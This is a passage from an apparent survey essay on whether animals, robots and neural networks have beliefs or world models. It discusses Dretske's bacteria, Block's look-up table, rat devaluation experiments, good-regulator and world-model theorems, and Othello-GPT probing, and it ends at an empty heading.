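Fred Dretske used these bacteria in "Misrepresentation" (1986). A bar magnet held nearby can draw one up into water with enough oxygen to kill it. As with the maze player's coin and corner, the magnetic particles could stand for either of two things, the direction of safe water or the direction of the magnetic field. They misrepresent in this case only if they stand for the direction of safe water. Dretske thought that nothing about so simple a creature determines which one they stand for, so we can't say that it has made a mistake.

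He thought a more complex animal could make a mistake. If it can detect the same danger by sight, sound and smell, and can learn new signs of it, then no single cue is present every time its internal state occurs. The best account of what the state stands for is then the danger itself, so the animal is wrong when the state occurs without the danger.

### The digger wasp

In a story that Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to pull it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times. In the story, the wasp has information about her burrow from her last inspection, but that information makes no difference to what she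 does next.

Evidence from real wasps supports the argument less well. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the forty repetitions to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, and after two or three attempts those wasps took the cricket straight in. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

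Keijzer describes other experiments that show even more flexibility in wasps. A related species keeps several nests going at once and visits each one to check on the larva and its food. Gerard Baerends and his wife secretly changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and showed that a single check affected how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. The imaginary wasp still illustrates having information without using it. But a real animal may be stuck in one routine and flexible in another, so an observer can learn little about the whole animal from one striking failure.

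### Block's look-up table

The last case is a machine whose behaviour is faultless. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) criticises the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. An early program by Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and giving a stock reply, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, which requires a machine to be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

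Block then described a machine that would meet this standard without any intelligence. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it finds one that matches the whole exchange so far and does the same. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, though he thought that Martians with mental processes quite different from ours could be just as intelligent as we are.

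Suppose the judge asks this machine for the capital of France, and later asks which country a tourist in Paris is visiting. Both answers are right, but they come from separate lines of text. The machine has no state that represents Paris being in France and contributes to both answers. If a programmer changed one line so that the machine named Rome as the capital of France, every other answer about Paris would stay the same.

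### Three marks of belief

Philosophers have proposed several criteria for belief that these cases don't meet. One is that a belief must be able to misrepresent, so its meaning must be definite enough for it to be false. Dretske's bacterium example was meant to illustrate this.

Another proposed difference between belief and tracking is that a belief can be used for many goals and inferences. In a 1981 essay, Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a food after it has made the rat ill with a person who believes the food is poisonous. Both can avoid the food, but the person can also warn a friend, feed it to an enemy or throw it away. Evans thought that a belief must be able to serve many different projects.

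Stephen Stich had made a similar point about inference in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978). Subdoxastic states carry information that helps produce beliefs, but they aren't beliefs themselves. For example, English speakers may store a rule of grammar that they use to understand sentences but can't state. Suppose one of them becomes convinced that if English has this rule, Noam Chomsky's theory is wrong. The speaker won't conclude that the theory is wrong, because the stored rule isn't available for such an inference.

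Evans's "generality constraint", from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is stricter. Anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that John is sad and that Harry is happy. A thermostat that can register "the room is too cold" can't recombine the parts to register that the furnace is too cold or that the room is too small.

The remaining mark comes from Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which contrasts simple detectors with decoupled representations. A cockroach runs when it feels a puff of air, and the state that detects the puff serves only to trigger that response. A decoupled representation tracks some feature of the world without being tied to any particular response. For example, a person can know for years where the nearest river is without acting on that knowledge.

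Not everyone thinks belief-like states must be so widely available. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have reasons for acting in one context that it can't use in another, as long as it can make mistakes. An experiment by Sarah Boysen and colleagues fits this description. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to the one who had pointed. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount and so received the smaller one. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, the same animals pointed to the smaller number. They could use what they had learned about the swap only when there was no food in front of them.

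### Does a rat know what the lever does?

An observer can't find these marks by watching one episode, because many combinations of belief and desire would explain it. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, therefore argues for studying how an animal responds to classes of situations. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend their more specific 1990 proposal. They would explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about its effect and a desire for that effect.

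An experimenter can therefore make the reward less valuable while pressing a lever still produces it, or leave the reward unchanged but make it no longer depend on pressing the lever.

The first method is called outcome devaluation. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Dickinson that had three stages:

1. Rats learned to press a lever for food.
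2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired the food with a mild toxin that made the rats ill, until they were reluctant to eat it.
3. The rats went back to the lever and could press it as they liked.

The rats pressed less than before. In such experiments, the lever usually delivers no food during the last stage, so the rats can't learn then that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Pressing has also never been followed by illness. A rat that had merely acquired an urge to press whenever it saw the lever would have no reason to press less. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

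Illness may simply have made the rats less active. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla addressed this possibility in 1985 by teaching each rat to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After the experimenters paired one reward with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it but kept doing the other. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later got a similar result without a toxin, by letting rats eat their fill of one reward just before the test.

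The second method, known as contingency degradation, makes the action pointless. Colwill and Rescorla again trained rats on a lever and a chain, then began giving them one of the rewards for free while they could still earn it. The rats performed the action that earned that reward less often and continued with the other. So they were sensitive to which action affected which outcome.

Rats can also learn things before they have any use for them. Blaisdell describes a 1930 study in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze full of dead ends. One group found food at the end every day, and another found none for the first ten days. When the second group found food on the eleventh day, their errors dropped sharply on the next run, to about the level of the first group. They must have been learning the layout while they wandered, so their knowledge of it is a good candidate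 for Sterelny's decoupled representation.

### Behaviour that fails the tests

Some behaviour looks purposeful but doesn't depend on its results. In an omission experiment, an animal gets food only if it refrains from doing something. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Eventually the signal no longer predicted food, so the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then began to follow the signal again, which made the pigeon resume pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, although it had repeated opportunities to learn that holding back brought food.

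Training can also make an action less sensitive to its outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an experiment in which Adams devalued the food that rats had earned by pressing a lever. Rats that had earned 100 rewards then pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing, even though they no longer wanted to eat the food. Psychologists call this behaviour a habit and explain it by a direct link between a situation and a response. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that an experimenter can tell which kind of behaviour a rat has only by running the devaluation test. During training, habitual lever presses look the same as any others.

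An animal can fail a test for reasons other than habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Apparently they had to learn that the food was worth less to them in that state. An experimenter who tested only rats without that experience might have concluded that they didn't know what the lever was for.

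Passing a planning test doesn't prove that an animal plans, either. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated two well-known planning studies, one with orangutans and bonobos and the other with ravens, using a simple model that learned the values of stimuli and actions from experience. The model reproduced the main patterns in both. Devaluation results are harder to explain this way, because the animal has to respond to a change in the reward without new experience of the action. But even they show only that the rat uses a few facts about levers and food, not that it can use those facts for as many purposes as a person could.

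### Two delivery robots

The same approach works for machines. Suppose two robots fetch a parcel from room 12 every morning and take it to reception. The route robot has a list of responses, such as turning left at the blue marker and picking up whatever is on the shelf at the red one. The map robot has a floor plan and a record of where things are, which it uses to work out a route to wherever it needs to go. On an ordinary morning they make exactly the same movements, so we can't tell from their success which one has the map.

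The table shows what happens when someone changes the situation.

| Change | Route robot | Map robot |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual corridor | Stops at the barrier | Goes round by another corridor |
| Ask for the parcel in the workshop | Takes it to reception | Takes it to the workshop |
| Move the parcel to room 15 unseen | Goes to room 12 | Goes to room 12 |
| Let the robot see the parcel in room 15 during another errand | Goes to room 12 | Goes to room 15 |
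| Move the parcel to room 15 unseen, then tell the robot to avoid it | Goes to room 12 | Avoids room 12 and may run into the parcel in room 15 |

Blocking the corridor separates the robots only if the map robot has another way round and the route robot has no stored response to barriers. A rule such as "if the way is blocked, go back and take the next left" might get the route robot to room 12 just as quickly as the map robot.

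Changing the goal is more informative, because the map robot can use the same record in a new way. The route robot could also handle a new goal if it had a separate list for every trip, but a building with 20 rooms would require 20 × 19 = 380 lists. If a corridor closed permanently, dozens of those lists might need rewriting, while the map robot would need to change one entry.

Moving the parcel unseen doesn't distinguish the robots on the first trip, although this is the change that most resembles the false-belief task. Both go to room 12, the map robot because its record is out of date and the route robot because it always goes there. Afterwards, the map robot finds the shelf empty, corrects its record and looks elsewhere, while the route robot goes back to room 12 the next morning.

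The last row is the most informative because it combines a mistake with a change of goal. The map robot would have gone to room 12 to fetch the parcel, and now it stays away from that room to avoid the parcel. One false record explains both errors, which is good evidence that the robot has a state that represents the parcel's location, can be wrong, and serves more than one goal.

Some rats seem to navigate by place and others by a learned turn. In a plus-shaped maze, an experimenter can teach a rat to find food by turning from one arm into another, and then start it from the opposite arm. A rat that has learned the place goes to where the food was, while one that has learned the turn makes the same turn and ends up on the other side. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* found that devaluing the food by letting rats eat their fill first made them less likely to go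 to the old place and more likely to make the old turn. Apparently, only the place strategy depended on wanting the food.

### People fail some of the tests

People sometimes behave like the route robot. Blaisdell gives the example of someone who rearranges the furniture and then walks to the corner where the armchair used to be. This behaviour fails the test, even though the person has many beliefs, including a correct one about where the chair is now.

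A failed test can show that a belief isn't guiding a particular action, but not that the agent has no beliefs. To show from behaviour alone that it has none, an observer would need to find failures in everything the agent does and rule out the possibility that the experiment changed the wrong thing. This is one reason agents without beliefs may seem rarer than they are. But observers can also be too cautious about ruling out beliefs. Heyes and Dickinson warn that if no result could ever count against an explanation in terms of beliefs, we would have to take such an explanation seriously for sunflowers turning towards the light.

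It is also unclear how easily practice turns human action into habit. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people with more training were less sensitive to devaluation, as rats are. But *The evaluation of devaluation* lists several failed attempts to repeat the finding. It suggests that many apparent habits in these experiments arise because the devaluation didn't work properly, so people still wanted the snack and had a good reason to keep pressing the button. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments that changed the link between action and reward instead. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, people who had practised for three days cut back just as much as people with less practice. A few days of pressing a key therefore seems to be a poor way to produce habits, though everyday habits may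 well be real.

### A large enough table passes them

The opposite problem is that the route robot could pass every test in the table above if its programmers had foreseen them all. Suppose the building has 20 rooms and 30 corridors. The robot's location, the place it last saw the parcel, and the place its owner wants the parcel could each be any of the 20 rooms, and each corridor could be open or closed. That makes 20 × 20 × 20 × 2³⁰ combinations, or about 8.6 trillion. A route robot with a lookup table giving the right move for each combination would behave just like the map robot in all of them.

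A table for conversation would have to be far larger. If there were just ten sensible choices for each of the first hundred words a judge might type, the machine would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) draws attention to his argument that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. If he is right, Block's machine does not undermine the test as a source of evidence. It may still undermine the idea that intelligence consists in passing the test, since that objection only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

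*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even this, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, would show that it isn't intelligent. For example, one could ask it about this morning's weather, which its programmers couldn't have known when they filled in the table. They could add a separate set of conversations for every possible state of the weather, but that would make the table even larger.

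An observer can often rule out a complete table in an actual robot by comparing the number of situations the robot handles with the size of its memory. If it does well in situations chosen at random from those 8.6 trillion, and its memory holds only a million entries, it can't be looking up a separate answer for each. But it might have either a map or a large collection of shortcuts that happen to cover most cases. Knowing how it was trained may not reveal which, since a network trained without an explicit model of its surroundings can still learn to plan. It helps if an engineer can find the state that seems to record the parcel's location, change it from room 12 to room 15, and check whether the robot then goes to room 15 when its task is to fetch the parcel and stays out when its task is to avoid it.

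## Theorems linking competent behaviour to beliefs

Several mathematical results seem to show that an agent that succeeds widely enough must have beliefs, or at least a world model, however it works inside. If so, agents without beliefs are rare among capable ones, and an observer can safely attribute beliefs to almost anything that keeps succeeding. These results seem to conflict with the example of the map robot and the route robot, which make the same movements on an ordinary morning. With a large enough table, the route robot could also keep up with any change to the building.

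### Coherent preferences

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent with coherent preferences behaves as if it had credences. His agent chooses between acts whose results depend on facts it may not know, and its preferences must meet several conditions. For instance, it must be able to rank any two acts, and if it prefers opening box A to opening box B, and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. For any agent that meets the conditions, exactly one set of credences, combined with a measure of how much the agent wants each result, accounts for its preferences. The agent always prefers the act whose results are better on average, weighted by those credences.

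Suppose a robot is indifferent between a prize worth 10 if the cup is in box A and a prize worth 30 if the cup is in box B. If the cup must be in one of them, the robot's credences are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, since 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30.

Savage's conditions are demanding. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that Savage needs an agent's full ranking of acts, while its policy reveals only the act it likes best. They also note that most current AI systems violate his rationality assumptions, and that it may be possible to fit credences and utilities even to a policy that picks actions at random, which requires no knowledge of the world. Coherence also has little to do with success, since a robot with perfectly coherent preferences could be almost certain that the cup is somewhere it isn't.

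### The good regulator

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that the best regulators are models of what they regulate. They concluded that a brain must learn by modelling its surroundings.

Suppose a heater has to keep a room at 20 degrees, and the right settings are 1 in mild weather, 2 in cool weather and 3 in cold weather. If it sometimes uses 2 and sometimes 3 in cool weather, the temperature will vary more than it needs to. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by entropy, which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. They showed that if a regulator, such as the heater, responds to one condition in ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring one response over another. In the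 best regulators, then, all the responses to a given condition lead to the same outcome, and the simplest of these regulators has a single fixed response to each condition.

This is much weaker than the title suggests, because "model" here means only that the condition determines the response. Conant and Ashby admit that regulators that aren't models can do equally well, but call them unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues note that a regulator that responds the same way to every condition would also count as a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Even if that were fixed, the best regulators would only be equivalent to ones that first reconstruct the state and then act on it, and might not reconstruct anything themselves.

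Wentworth also describes a case in which an agent would have to store something like a belief. Suppose a robot looks round the kitchen in the morning and learns its task in the afternoon. It must do as well as possible at every task it might get, while storing as little information as it can. The robot has to remember two mornings differently if its observations justify different credences about the kitchen and at least one possible task calls for different behaviour depending on which credences are right. If the observations justify the same credences, storing different memories would waste space. So what the robot stores corresponds exactly to the credences its evidence justifies.

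This comes close to a state that combines with many goals to guide action. But the argument applies only to a robot that always chooses as well as it could and stores no more than it must. A robot with a large disk could keep the morning's video instead.

### Interpretation maps

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead ask when an observer can consistently treat an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

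In this model, the agent and its environment are two connected machines that move in steps. The agent's internal state, *x*, determines its action, *a*. The environment responds by moving from its current state, *y*, to a new one and sending the agent a sensor reading, *s*. The agent's old state and the reading then determine its new state. Nothing happens by chance, so the two starting states determine everything that follows.

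The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the "good set". For a thermostat, the good set might contain every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call such a group a regulating set.

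An interpretation map ψ assigns to each internal state x the set ψ(x) of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible. The agent is certain of the environment's state if this set has one member, and has ruled nothing out if it contains every environment state.

The map must also change in a reasonable way as evidence comes in. Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x), takes action *a* and gets reading s. This person can work out what each of those states would have turned into and cross off any that would have produced a different reading. The consistency condition is that the set assigned to the agent's new state, x′, must include everything the person has not crossed off:

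update(ψ(x), *a*, s) ⊆ ψ(x′)

The new set may be larger than the person's list, since an agent can forget things, but it must include every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can give it a consistent map of this kind on which it always believes that its goal is being met. For the proof, let ψ(x) be the set of all environment states that occur with the internal state x in the regulating set. The two machines never leave the regulating set, so whatever a state y in ψ(x) turns into must be among the states assigned to the agent's next internal state, as consistency requires. Every combination in the regulating set meets the goal, so the agent always "believes" that its goal is being met.

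### A ball and two boxes

Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes, left or right. At first the lids are open, and a robot's camera reports "left" or "right". Then the lids shut for good and the camera reports nothing more. The robot succeeds if it points to the box with the ball whenever the lids are shut. The ball stays in the same box wherever the robot points.

The robot has three internal states. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "saw left" or "saw right" when the report arrives, and it then stays there. Four combinations make up a regulating set: waiting with the ball on view on the left, waiting with the ball on view on the right, "saw left" with the ball shut in the left box, and "saw right" with the ball shut in the right box. Each of these leads to another on the list or stays the same. They give the following map:

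| Robot's state | Action | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Does nothing | The lids are open, and the ball is on the left or the right |
| Saw left | Points left | The lids are shut, and the ball is on the left |
| Saw right | Points right | The lids are shut, and the ball is on the right |

When the camera's output is "left", a person in the robot's position would rule out the right-hand box and expect the lids to shut, which leaves one possibility. The map assigns exactly that possibility to "saw left".

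Without memory, the robot has only one internal state and therefore only one action. If that action is pointing left, it succeeds only when the ball starts on the left. The regulating set contains two environment states, left with the lids open and left with the lids shut, and the map assigns both to the robot's only state. The robot supposedly believes throughout that the ball is on the left.

If the ball is actually on the right, the camera reports "right", which this belief had ruled out. The person has now ruled out every possibility, so the consistency condition doesn't constrain the next belief. The robot can keep "believing" that the ball is on the left, and keep pointing there, without violating the condition.

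A robot with only one internal state can't succeed at this task from both starting positions, because it would have to point both ways from the same state. A robot that succeeds from both must end up in different states depending on where the ball went. This is true however anyone interprets the robot, but it shows only that the robot's memory tracks the ball. Whether the memory is also a belief depends on whether the robot could use it for another goal, such as pointing to the empty box.

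Oddly, the beliefs that the theorem supplies are also never false as long as the agent and its environment stay in the regulating set, because the true state of the environment is always one of those the agent considers possible. To attribute a false belief, the observer has to separate the world the agent is in from the world it "thinks" it is in, which the definitions allow. For example, if someone moves the ball behind the closed lids, the robot remains in "saw left" and the map now assigns it a false belief.

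### The doorstop

A doorstop has one state, takes in nothing and does nothing, but it achieves its goal of holding a door open, so the theorem applies to it. Virgo and colleagues spell out the belief it supposedly has, which is that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set and will still be in one of them at the next step. The doorstop therefore never has a reason to revise this belief.

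Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation that assigns a belief to a doorstop trivial, and see no need to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one remains. The belief assigned to the detective changes with every clue. Many systems fall between these extremes, and Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is. Their theorem gives every successful agent a belief only if trivial cases like the doorstop count, so it doesn't show that agents without beliefs are rare in any useful sense.

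A constant map doesn't show that the machine is as simple as a doorstop either. An observer can assign the belief "anything is possible" to every state of any machine, including the robot that remembers the ball, and this assignment passes the consistency test because it never rules anything out.

The beliefs an observer can attribute also depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the agent. Suppose the robot with one state stands on a turntable, and the person who puts the ball in a box turns it to face that box. The robot can succeed every time by pointing straight ahead. If the turntable counts as part of the environment, the robot has the constant belief that the ball is wherever the turntable faces. If it counts as part of the robot, the robot has a state for each direction, and its beliefs change with the ball's position. The choice of goal also matters. If the robot that always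 points left only had to make sure that the ball was in one of the boxes, it would always succeed, and an observer could say it had no idea which box held the ball.

### One machine, several beliefs

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced interpretation maps in a version that uses probabilities. Each internal state of a machine stands for a set of credences, which must change as probability theory requires when the machine gets new evidence. One of the paper's examples is a machine that records coin tosses by storing only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is in use.

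Suppose the machine has seen three heads and one tail, so it stores the difference, 2. If the first coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, each extra head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and a credence of 0.8. If the rates are three-quarters and one-quarter, each extra head triples the odds, which gives 9 to 1 and a credence of 0.9. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the machine favours either. An observer might choose between them by finding out which coins the designer had in mind.

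Observers can't attribute just any beliefs they like, because whether a machine's states change in the way a given interpretation requires is a matter of fact. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if every state can lead to every other state, whatever the input. A device whose memory jumps between states at random therefore has no beliefs worth attributing, at least if beliefs have to follow the laws of probability exactly.

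Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals to these interpretations. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical description of a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) They require the machine to choose the best action given the beliefs and goal that the observer assigns to it. Unlike Dennett, who tests whether attributing beliefs improves prediction, they test only whether the attribution is consistent. They accept some strange results, such as that a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing its surroundings.

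### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues aim for a result that depends less on the observer. They set out to prove that an agent needs a model of the world to achieve a wide enough range of goals. This would challenge the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because the world is its own best model.

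Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a list of approximate transition probabilities. A transition probability is the chance that a particular action in a particular situation will lead to a particular result. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a system that generates both observations and actions.

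Their agent acts in a world with finitely many states and always sees which state the world is in. The rules of the world never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists. Their example is a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest list. The agent's failure rate compares it with the best possible agent. If the failure rate is 0.04, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to a given depth is at least 96% of the best possible chance.

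Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and an outsider wants to learn this figure just by watching what the robot chooses. The outsider gives it an either-or goal:

- raise its left arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times; or
- raise its right arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times.

The robot raises an arm to show which result it is betting on, then presses the button ten times whichever arm it raised. If k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so a perfect robot raises its right arm to bet on more than two. If k is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 0.65, so it raises its left arm to bet on at most three. The outsider tries each value of k in turn, sees the robot switch arms at 3, and estimates the probability of an opening as 3 in 10. By repeating this for every situation, action and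 result, the outsider can recover the whole world model. The method needs only the robot's choices, so it works however the robot is built inside.

An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, because near the switch the two options are almost equally likely and choosing the worse one only slightly raises its chance of failing. But it can't switch very early or very late without failing too often, so its competence limits the error in the estimate.

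### How accurate the recovered model is

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues gives this limit. For a transition probability p, a goal depth n and a failure rate δ, the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Twenty-five presses of the button make a goal of depth 51, because each press takes two steps and raising an arm takes one. With a failure rate of 0.04 and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.10, so the outsider can place the probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. Reducing the maximum error to 0.01 would require goals of depth about 5,200.

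For a probability of 0.01, the limit at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the outsider couldn't tell an event that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues accept this and conclude that agents like these need not learn about rare events. An outsider relying on the theorem could therefore credit a delivery robot with knowing that lifts usually work, but not that they sometimes break down.

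Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent. If it does at least that well on every goal up to a depth of 481, the limit for a probability of 0.5 is again 0.10.

Richens and colleagues also write that the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n, which their appendix shows is a separate estimate from their formula. The formula holds for any depth and any failure rate below 1, but for a perfect agent it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The faster rate comes from approximating the number of openings by a bell curve, which is accurate only when the failure rate is small and the number of tries is large. With a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.04 and 1,000 presses, the formula allows an error of 0.016 and the approximation gives about 0.003. With 25 presses the approximation gives 0.12, which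 is no improvement on the formula. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the formula unchanged.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, then queried them with goals of varying maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents had explicit models and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover an existing model, but not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

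### Agents with only immediate goals

The result depends on goals with several steps. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only ever has to bring about an outcome with its next action, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect at doing so.

Suppose a red button and a blue button are equally likely to open a door, and an agent has one press to open it. Pressing either button is optimal, whether both work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. If an optimal agent presses red, an outsider learns that red works at least as well as blue, but not how well either works.

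So an agent can act flawlessly within a narrow range without having a world model, because a list of the best actions is enough. The theorem doesn't show that such agents lack world models, since a good physicist, who has one, could also press the red button. Neither theorem covers the maze player from earlier. Its goal takes many steps, but it has only that one goal, so we can't query it with others.

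### Random agents and hidden states

Cifuentes extends Theorem 1 to agents that act partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that may fail half the time can toss a coin between the two options whatever k is, and the outsider then learns nothing from its choices. When the rate is below one half, the outsider looks for the point where the agent starts to favour the other arm. The guarantee is weaker than in Theorem 1. With 25 presses, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.04, the limit on the error rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

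Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The outsider might ask the robot either to open the door with one press or to have it stay shut for several presses in a row. If the button works 30% of the time, the chance of three failures in a row is 34% and the chance of four is 24%. A perfect robot therefore aims for the door to stay shut when the number is three and to open when it is four. From these two choices alone, the outsider can tell that the probability is between 28% and 32%.

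The most surprising extension is to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. Cifuentes proves that the result for random agents still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals concern what really happens, not what the agent observes. After raising an arm, a blind agent can wander and press things at random, and sooner or later it will have pressed the button often enough. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out. The only hard part is deciding which arm to raise, and for that it needs the transition probability.

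Cifuentes notes that the result would fail if the goals concerned only what the agent observes. If everything looks the same to the agent, every policy does equally well and it doesn't need to know anything. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

This matters for an agent like the household robot, whose belief was about where an unseen cup was at a given moment. In the original theorem, the agent can always see everything. The extension allows some things to be hidden, but the agent can do as well as possible without keeping track of them. Both results concern how the world works, so neither shows that a capable agent must have beliefs about the world's current state.

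### Whether the agent uses the model

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to any agent that meets its conditions, including one that works from a look-up table. Suppose a programmer fills in a table that tells the robot which arm to raise for each value of k. An outsider can recover the figure of 30% by finding where the entries change from right to left, but nothing in the table stands for that figure. If someone repaired the button so it worked more often, the programmer would have to correct the entries one by one, as with the route robot's lists.

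Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a world model, and that the agent might not use it for planning or anything else. They also describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. That is true of the table as well, since whoever filled it in had to know how often the button worked, but that knowledge may have been the programmer's rather than the agent's.

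Like the beliefs in the two-box example, the recovered model is bound to match the real world, within the margin of error, because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds there. Richens and colleagues offer a version that could reveal an agent's mistakes. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, even if that model is wrong, and the same method then recovers the model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which a doubter would deny.

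The best reason to expect a broadly capable agent to have a world model combines the theorem with the fact that memory is too limited for a complete table. Even for the simplified either-or goals that Cifuentes describes, the number of goals grows exponentially with depth, too fast for a table to cover the deeper ones. But Wentworth's argument proves that limited memory requires a world model only if the agent is perfect and wastes nothing. A trained network doesn't meet either condition, so it could still rely on shortcuts instead.

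## Experiments on small networks in fully known worlds

A network can succeed by using either a model of its world or a collection of shortcuts, so researchers also inspect its internal activity to find out which it uses. This is hard with a network trained on ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of the facts the text depends on. Many experiments therefore use small networks trained on a board game, a simulated city or a simple random process. The experimenter can calculate the true state of such a world at every step, check whether the network's activity represents it, and alter the activity so that it represents something false. If the altered state works like a belief, the network's behaviour should change in a way the experimenter can predict.

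### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and a disc may do so many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3". Its input included neither the board nor the rules, and each square was an arbitrary symbol that didn't indicate which squares were its neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It can't have memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02%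 when Li and colleagues removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity, which consists of 512 numbers after each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to score each possible state of a square (black, white or empty). The researchers chose the weights using games in which they knew the board, then tested the probe on other games. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer of its own, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% on an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful baseline because even it passes on some information about the moves.

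### Editing the board

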